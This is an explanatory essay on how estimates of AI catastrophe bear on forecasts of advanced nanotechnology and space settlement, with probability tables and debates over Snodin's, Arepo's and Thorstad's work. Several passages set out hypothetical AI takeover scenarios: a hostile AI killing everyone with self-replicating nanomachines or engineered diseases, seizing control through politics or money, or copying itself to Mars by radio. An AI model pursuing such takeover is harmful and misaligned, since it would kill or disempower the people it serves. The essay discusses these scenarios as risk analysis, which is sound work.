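Advanced AI could produce new kinds of nanotechnology and help people settle space. Either development might also cause a catastrophe or help people survive one. A higher p(doom) therefore doesn't always lower a forecast of these technologies. An AI that killed everyone would reduce human life expectancy to zero, but it might still build factories and spacecraft for its own purposes.

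Suppose someone sees a 20% chance of AI takeover this century. She thinks advanced nanotechnology by 2100 is 40% likely if humans stay in control and 80% likely if they don't. Her overall forecast is 48% (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80%), and it rises to 60% if she raises her probability of takeover to 50%. But the same change lowers her forecast that humans will have the technology and still be in control from 32% to 20%.

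### Atomically precise manufacturing

Researchers use "nanotechnology" for most work on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres across, including carbon nanotubes and folded DNA. Forecasts of catastrophe usually concern atomically precise manufacturing, which is much more ambitious. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes it as a proposed way to build large objects from data files, with atomic precision, out of common materials.

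Eric Drexler, who developed the idea, imagines a desktop factory in which tiny machines guide reactive molecules into place, instead of relying on random collisions as ordinary chemistry does. He calculated that such factories could double society's stock of productive equipment in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). At that rate, one kilogram of machinery could grow to a million tonnes in about three and a half days if it never ran short of materials or energy.

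Ribosomes in living cells join amino acids into proteins, which shows that molecular machines can make precise products. Nobody has shown that fast, stiff, general-purpose machines can do the same. According to GiveWell, the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that it could not reliably predict how fast or accurate factories built from such machines might be.

### Snodin's estimate for 2040

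In 2022 Ben Snodin, then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, estimated when "advanced nanotechnology" might arrive. He used the term for any nanoscale technology that could roughly match a modest version of Drexler's factory, making complex products for $1,000 a kilogram or less and producing its own weight in goods within three days. He put the chance that this is physically possible at 20–70%. If it is possible, his median estimate for its arrival was about 2110.

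| Route to advanced nanotechnology by 2040 | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any transformative AI | Direct guess | 1–2% |
| After transformative AI | 16% that such AI arrives by 2040 × 50% that the technology is possible × 40% that someone then develops it in time | About 3% |
| Either route | Sum | 4–5% |

Snodin called these numbers "very made up and not stable" and invited readers to substitute their own. Someone who thinks transformative AI is 50% likely by 2040 would get 10% for the second route. The estimate includes no probability of catastrophe, so the 3% covers both nanotechnology that people control and nanotechnology that an AI builds after a takeover.

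One reader with technical knowledge of the field found both totals astonishingly high and put the chance below 1 in 10,000. The reader saw no research programme that could succeed by 2040 and thought success would take several breakthroughs in a row from a small number of researchers. The reader also saw no profit or arms race that would attract funding, and thought computer simulations were too slow and inaccurate to replace much of the work.

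Snodin agreed that the world was not on track, but thought it very hard to justify 99.99% confidence. He was mainly thinking of an AI that falls short of transformative but greatly speeds up science. He also thought the problem might be easier than it looks, because few people have tried to solve it. The reader answered that machine learning would not help much with structures so unlike the ones it has data on. They also warned that people who refuse to give very low probabilities end up giving nearly the same probability to increasingly specific scenarios.

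The objection is stronger against the 1–2% than against the total. If transformative AI has a 16% chance of arriving by 2040, an overall probability below 1 in 10,000 means that such AI would have less than a 1 in 1,600 chance of producing the technology in time. So low a chance is hard to defend without knowing what the AI could do. The disagreement is also partly about definitions. The reader gave about a 1% chance by 2040 to a weaker technology, which would make the kinds of things living cells make, but perhaps a hundred times more productively.

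### Forecasts that have already failed

In 1995 Drexler gave a rough date of 2015 for molecular nanotechnology, and in 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive no later than 2010. Both dates passed without anything close to a working factory. Snodin guessed in 2022 that researchers had come perhaps 10% of the way in 35 years. At that pace the rest would take 315 years, so he must expect progress to speed up a lot to give a median of 2110.

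Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate of the technology, told GiveWell in 2015 that a dangerous or transformative version might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The decade passed without such a version, but that doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because the condition was not met. Snodin's impression in 2022 was that most researchers in the relevant fields had never heard of the idea.

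Yudkowsky's failed guess is a good reason to distrust confident dates for nanotechnology, including his own. It is weaker evidence against his present views on AI, because his 1999 guess was about when nanotechnology would arrive, while his current argument is about what a superhuman AI could invent.

### Nanotechnology as a weapon

Drexler's factories would be dangerous even without AI. GiveWell expected that they would make weapons much easier to design and to mass-produce cheaply, and was especially concerned about new kinds of drones and about centrifuges for enriching uranium. Small groups could become as dangerous as states, and states might race one another to get the technology, or attack a rival that was about to get it.

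The best-known nanotechnology disaster scenario is "grey goo", in which self-replicating machines consume the Earth's resources to make copies of themselves. Drexler says this could not happen by accident, because someone would have to design the machines to do it. He and Phoenix think other dangers from the technology are more likely and expect them to appear sooner.

Snodin also sees ways nanotechnology could reduce risk. For example, states might replace nuclear and biological weapons with new ones that are more useful to them and less likely to end humanity. But nanotechnology could also make computers cheaper and more powerful, which could bring transformative AI sooner. He is very unsure whether the technology would be good or bad overall.

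Yudkowsky has described how a hostile AI might use nanotechnology. The AI would design "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements from the air. They would spread around the world on the wind, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment. He presents this as a lower bound on what such an AI could do.

In 2023 a computational physicist reviewed the research closest to this scenario. From the early 2000s the Nanofactory Collaboration had tried to build diamond-like structures by placing atoms mechanically. It planned to have commercial factories by 2030. The basic step was to carry two carbon atoms on the tip of a tool, attach them to a diamond surface and pull the tool away.

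Placing atoms is much harder than laying bricks because atoms bond to whatever is holding them. The physicist compared it to gluing a brick to your hand, gluing it to a wall and then ripping your hand away. In one set of simulations, the best tool deposited its atoms in only one attempt out of five. A later paper claimed success on every attempt in a better simulation, but the physicist doubted this. Tools could also fuse together if they touched.

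The diamond experiments stopped even earlier. In ten months, Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham got only a few blurred images of the diamond surface, so they switched to silicon. Without clear images, nobody could have checked whether the atoms were in the right place. Moriarty expected Drexler's factories to take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if they ever worked.

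One reader of the review agreed that ordinary human research would probably not achieve this soon, but thought the more important question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. The reader guessed a 50% chance that they could build some kind of very powerful nanofactory, but only about 5% that it would use diamond-like materials. The physicist was more than 95% sure that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible, but did not know how much more impressive.

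They disagreed mainly about experiments. The physicist argued that an AI relying on human laboratories would have to work at human speed, and that building an automated laboratory would take years. The reader thought an AI could build one in a year or two if it had a country that obeyed it. But an AI that already controlled a country might not need nanotechnology to take over.

### P(doom) without nanotechnology

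Ruling out nanotechnology would lower a person's p(doom) only to the extent that the estimate depends on it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that an AI will try to kill everyone. She gives it a 50% chance of succeeding with nanotechnology and, independently, a 60% chance of succeeding with other methods, such as engineered diseases. The chance that at least one would work is 80%, so her probability of extinction is 20%, which would fall to 15% if she ruled out nanotechnology.

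If she thought the other methods had only a 10% chance of working, her estimate would fall from about 14% to 2.5%. So she can't tell how much the chemistry matters until she decides how likely the other methods are to work.

The effect is smaller for a p(doom) that includes disempowerment. Ryan Greenblatt expects about three-quarters of AI takeovers to leave some people alive, and an AI could gain control through politics, money or ordinary weapons. Without nanotechnology, it would probably need human workers to run power stations and factories until it had enough robots. That would give it a reason to keep people alive for a while and give them more time to notice the danger and respond.

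### Space settlement as a series of states

Some people hope that settling space would protect humanity from extinction. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, by a forum writer known as Arepo, includes a calculator for estimating the chance that civilisation will settle space. The calculator uses a Markov chain, in which civilisation moves between states with set probabilities until it reaches either extinction or lasting safety.

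*Update an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* defines the states civilisation can be in. The present "time of perils" began with nuclear weapons in 1945. A "multiplanetary" civilisation has at least two isolated settlements, each able to survive and found new settlements without the others. An "interstellar" civilisation has self-sustaining colonies around at least two stars, or has become equally safe in some other way. A disaster can send civilisation back to an industrial or preindustrial state, from which it might recover and enter a new time of perils.

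The table uses one set of Arepo's rough estimates. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Next state | Chance of moving there from the present | Chance of eventually becoming interstellar from there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 7% | 0% | 0 |
| Preindustrial | 7% | 23% | 1.6 points |
| Industrial | 14% | 27% | 3.8 points |
| Future time of perils | 21% | 28% | 5.9 points |
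| Multiplanetary | 46% | 78% | 36 points |
| Interstellar | 5% | 100% | 5 points |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **About 52%** |

Becoming multiplanetary would raise the chance of lasting safety from 52% to 78%. This 26-point gain is half the loss from extinction, which would reduce the chance from 52% to zero.

These results depend heavily on the probabilities people enter. Using other people's estimates, the chance of becoming interstellar ranges from about 17% to 98%. At both extremes, reaching the multiplanetary state would add less than two percentage points to that chance. The most pessimistic person expected most multiplanetary civilisations to fall back into a time of perils, while the most optimistic thought humanity was almost certain to succeed anyway.

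### Adding AI to the model

Arepo didn't include AI as a separate danger because it doesn't fit the model well. Nuclear war could happen repeatedly, but Arepo expects AGI to lead quickly to extinction, lasting safety, or a world that continues much as before with a powerful new tool. The next table adds AGI as a step before the others, using invented probabilities for the three outcomes and Arepo's 52% for worlds that continue as before.

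| View | AI causes extinction | AI brings lasting safety | World continues as before | Chance of becoming interstellar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower AI risk | 20% | 30% | 50% | 56% |
| Higher AI risk | 40% | 22.5% | 37.5% | 42% |
| Higher AI risk, but also more hope | 40% | 50% | 10% | 55% |

Doubling the risk of extinction from AI lowers the chance of humanity becoming interstellar from 56% to 42% if both other outcomes shrink in proportion. In the last row the risk is just as high, but the chance of becoming interstellar hardly changes, because this person expects AI to lead either to extinction or to interstellar expansion. Two people can therefore give similar chances of humanity becoming interstellar even if one's p(doom) is twice the other's.

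Public forecasts of space settlement are rarely this consistent with forecasts of catastrophe. In March 2024 Arepo listed several figures from the forecasting platform Metaculus, including a 70% chance that humans would have a sustainable presence beyond Earth by 2100 and a 2% chance of human extinction by then. Another figure was a chance of about 48% that AGI would arrive by 2100 and kill more than 95% of people.

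One person could consistently believe all three only if they expected nearly all the AI catastrophes to leave survivors. If the deaths also came before 2100, at least 18% of possible futures would have to include both the catastrophe and a lasting presence in space (70% + 48% − 100%). More likely, the figures came from different groups of forecasters, or those answering the settlement question gave little thought to catastrophe.

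### Thorstad's case against relying on settlement

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that settling space would make humanity much safer. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a simple model in which every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected number of further centuries that humanity survives is then

(1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect only four more centuries, compared with 999 if it stays at 0.1%. Preventing extinction this century is therefore worth far more if the danger will soon pass than if it will continue.

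People who study catastrophic risks often estimate that the present danger is high. The philosopher Toby Ord puts existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risks gave a median of 19% for human extinction by then. People who accept such figures but still expect a long future need a reason to think the risk will fall, and they often cite space settlement.

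Thorstad replies that space settlement mostly protects against dangers that make up little of Ord's total risk. An asteroid or a supervolcano is very unlikely to destroy two planets at once, but Ord puts all natural risks this century at only 1 in 10,000. Removing them would lower his total from 16.67% to about 16.66%, and also removing climate change, which he puts at 1 in 1,000, would lower it to about 16.6%. Most of the total comes from other human-made dangers, especially engineered diseases and AI with the wrong goals.

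Some readers thought this underestimated the protection. One argued in the forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that the risk can't plausibly stay constant as humanity grows, because killing 10²⁰ people should be harder than killing 10¹⁰. Another pointed out that it would be hard for a disease to reach Mars unnoticed, or to spread between sealed habitats once it arrived. That reader thought settlements could double in number every century, and that about ten would be enough to protect against any disaster not aimed at all of them.

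Thorstad agreed that settlements would help with disasters like COVID-19. But the pessimists' worst cases involve someone acting deliberately, for example by infecting everyone with a dormant virus and activating it later. That person might also infect people bound for Mars. Thorstad also thought the proposed growth was too fast, because doubling every century would produce more than a million settlements in 2,000 years. The reader answered that settlements could include asteroids and artificial habitats as well as planets.

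### Why AI differs from a local disaster

Settlements protect humanity only from dangers that strike them separately. Suppose each settlement has an 8% chance per century of being destroyed by a local disaster, and there may also be a shared danger that would destroy them all. If c is the chance of the shared danger and n is the number of settlements, the chance of extinction in a century is

c + (1 − c) × 0.08ⁿ

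| Settlements | No shared danger | 10% shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 17.2% |
| 2 | 0.64% | 10.6% |
| 10 | About 1 in 100 billion | 10% |

With no shared danger, a few settlements make humanity almost completely safe. With a 10% shared danger, the risk can never fall below 10%, however many settlements there are. A hostile AI probably belongs in the last column, because it could send copies of itself by radio to computers on Mars within minutes, whereas an asteroid that hits Earth does nothing to Mars.

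Space settlement may also come too late to protect against an AI catastrophe. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) notes that speeding up settlement could be a priority if people can settle space before a catastrophe and before some other technology transforms civilisation. The Metaculus forecasts that Arepo listed put the first birth on another world in 2075, and a settlement that could survive without Earth would presumably take much longer. LEAP's median expert expects AGI by 2050 if it arrives this century.

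The long-run case for settlement is stronger if the danger from AI comes only once. One of Thorstad's readers argued that the first superhuman AI will either kill everyone or not, and that if it doesn't, it could stop later AIs from doing so. The remaining dangers would then be the kind that settlements protect against. In the example above, humanity would have to survive one century with a 10% shared danger, and after that ten settlements would make extinction extremely unlikely. If the 10% danger returned every century, humanity could expect only nine more centuries.

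Thorstad mentions that AI itself might end the time of perils, but sets the question aside as too large for the paper. The reader's argument also assumes that an AI that is safe at first will stay safe, which Growiec and Prettner do not assume in their model.

A larger civilisation could also create new shared dangers. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that self-replicating machines or exotic physics might be able to destroy every settlement in a galaxy. If a million star systems each had a one-in-a-million chance per century of starting such a disaster, the chance that at least one would do so in a given century is 63%. Only a very strong galaxy-wide government could keep that risk down, and distance would make its rules hard to enforce.
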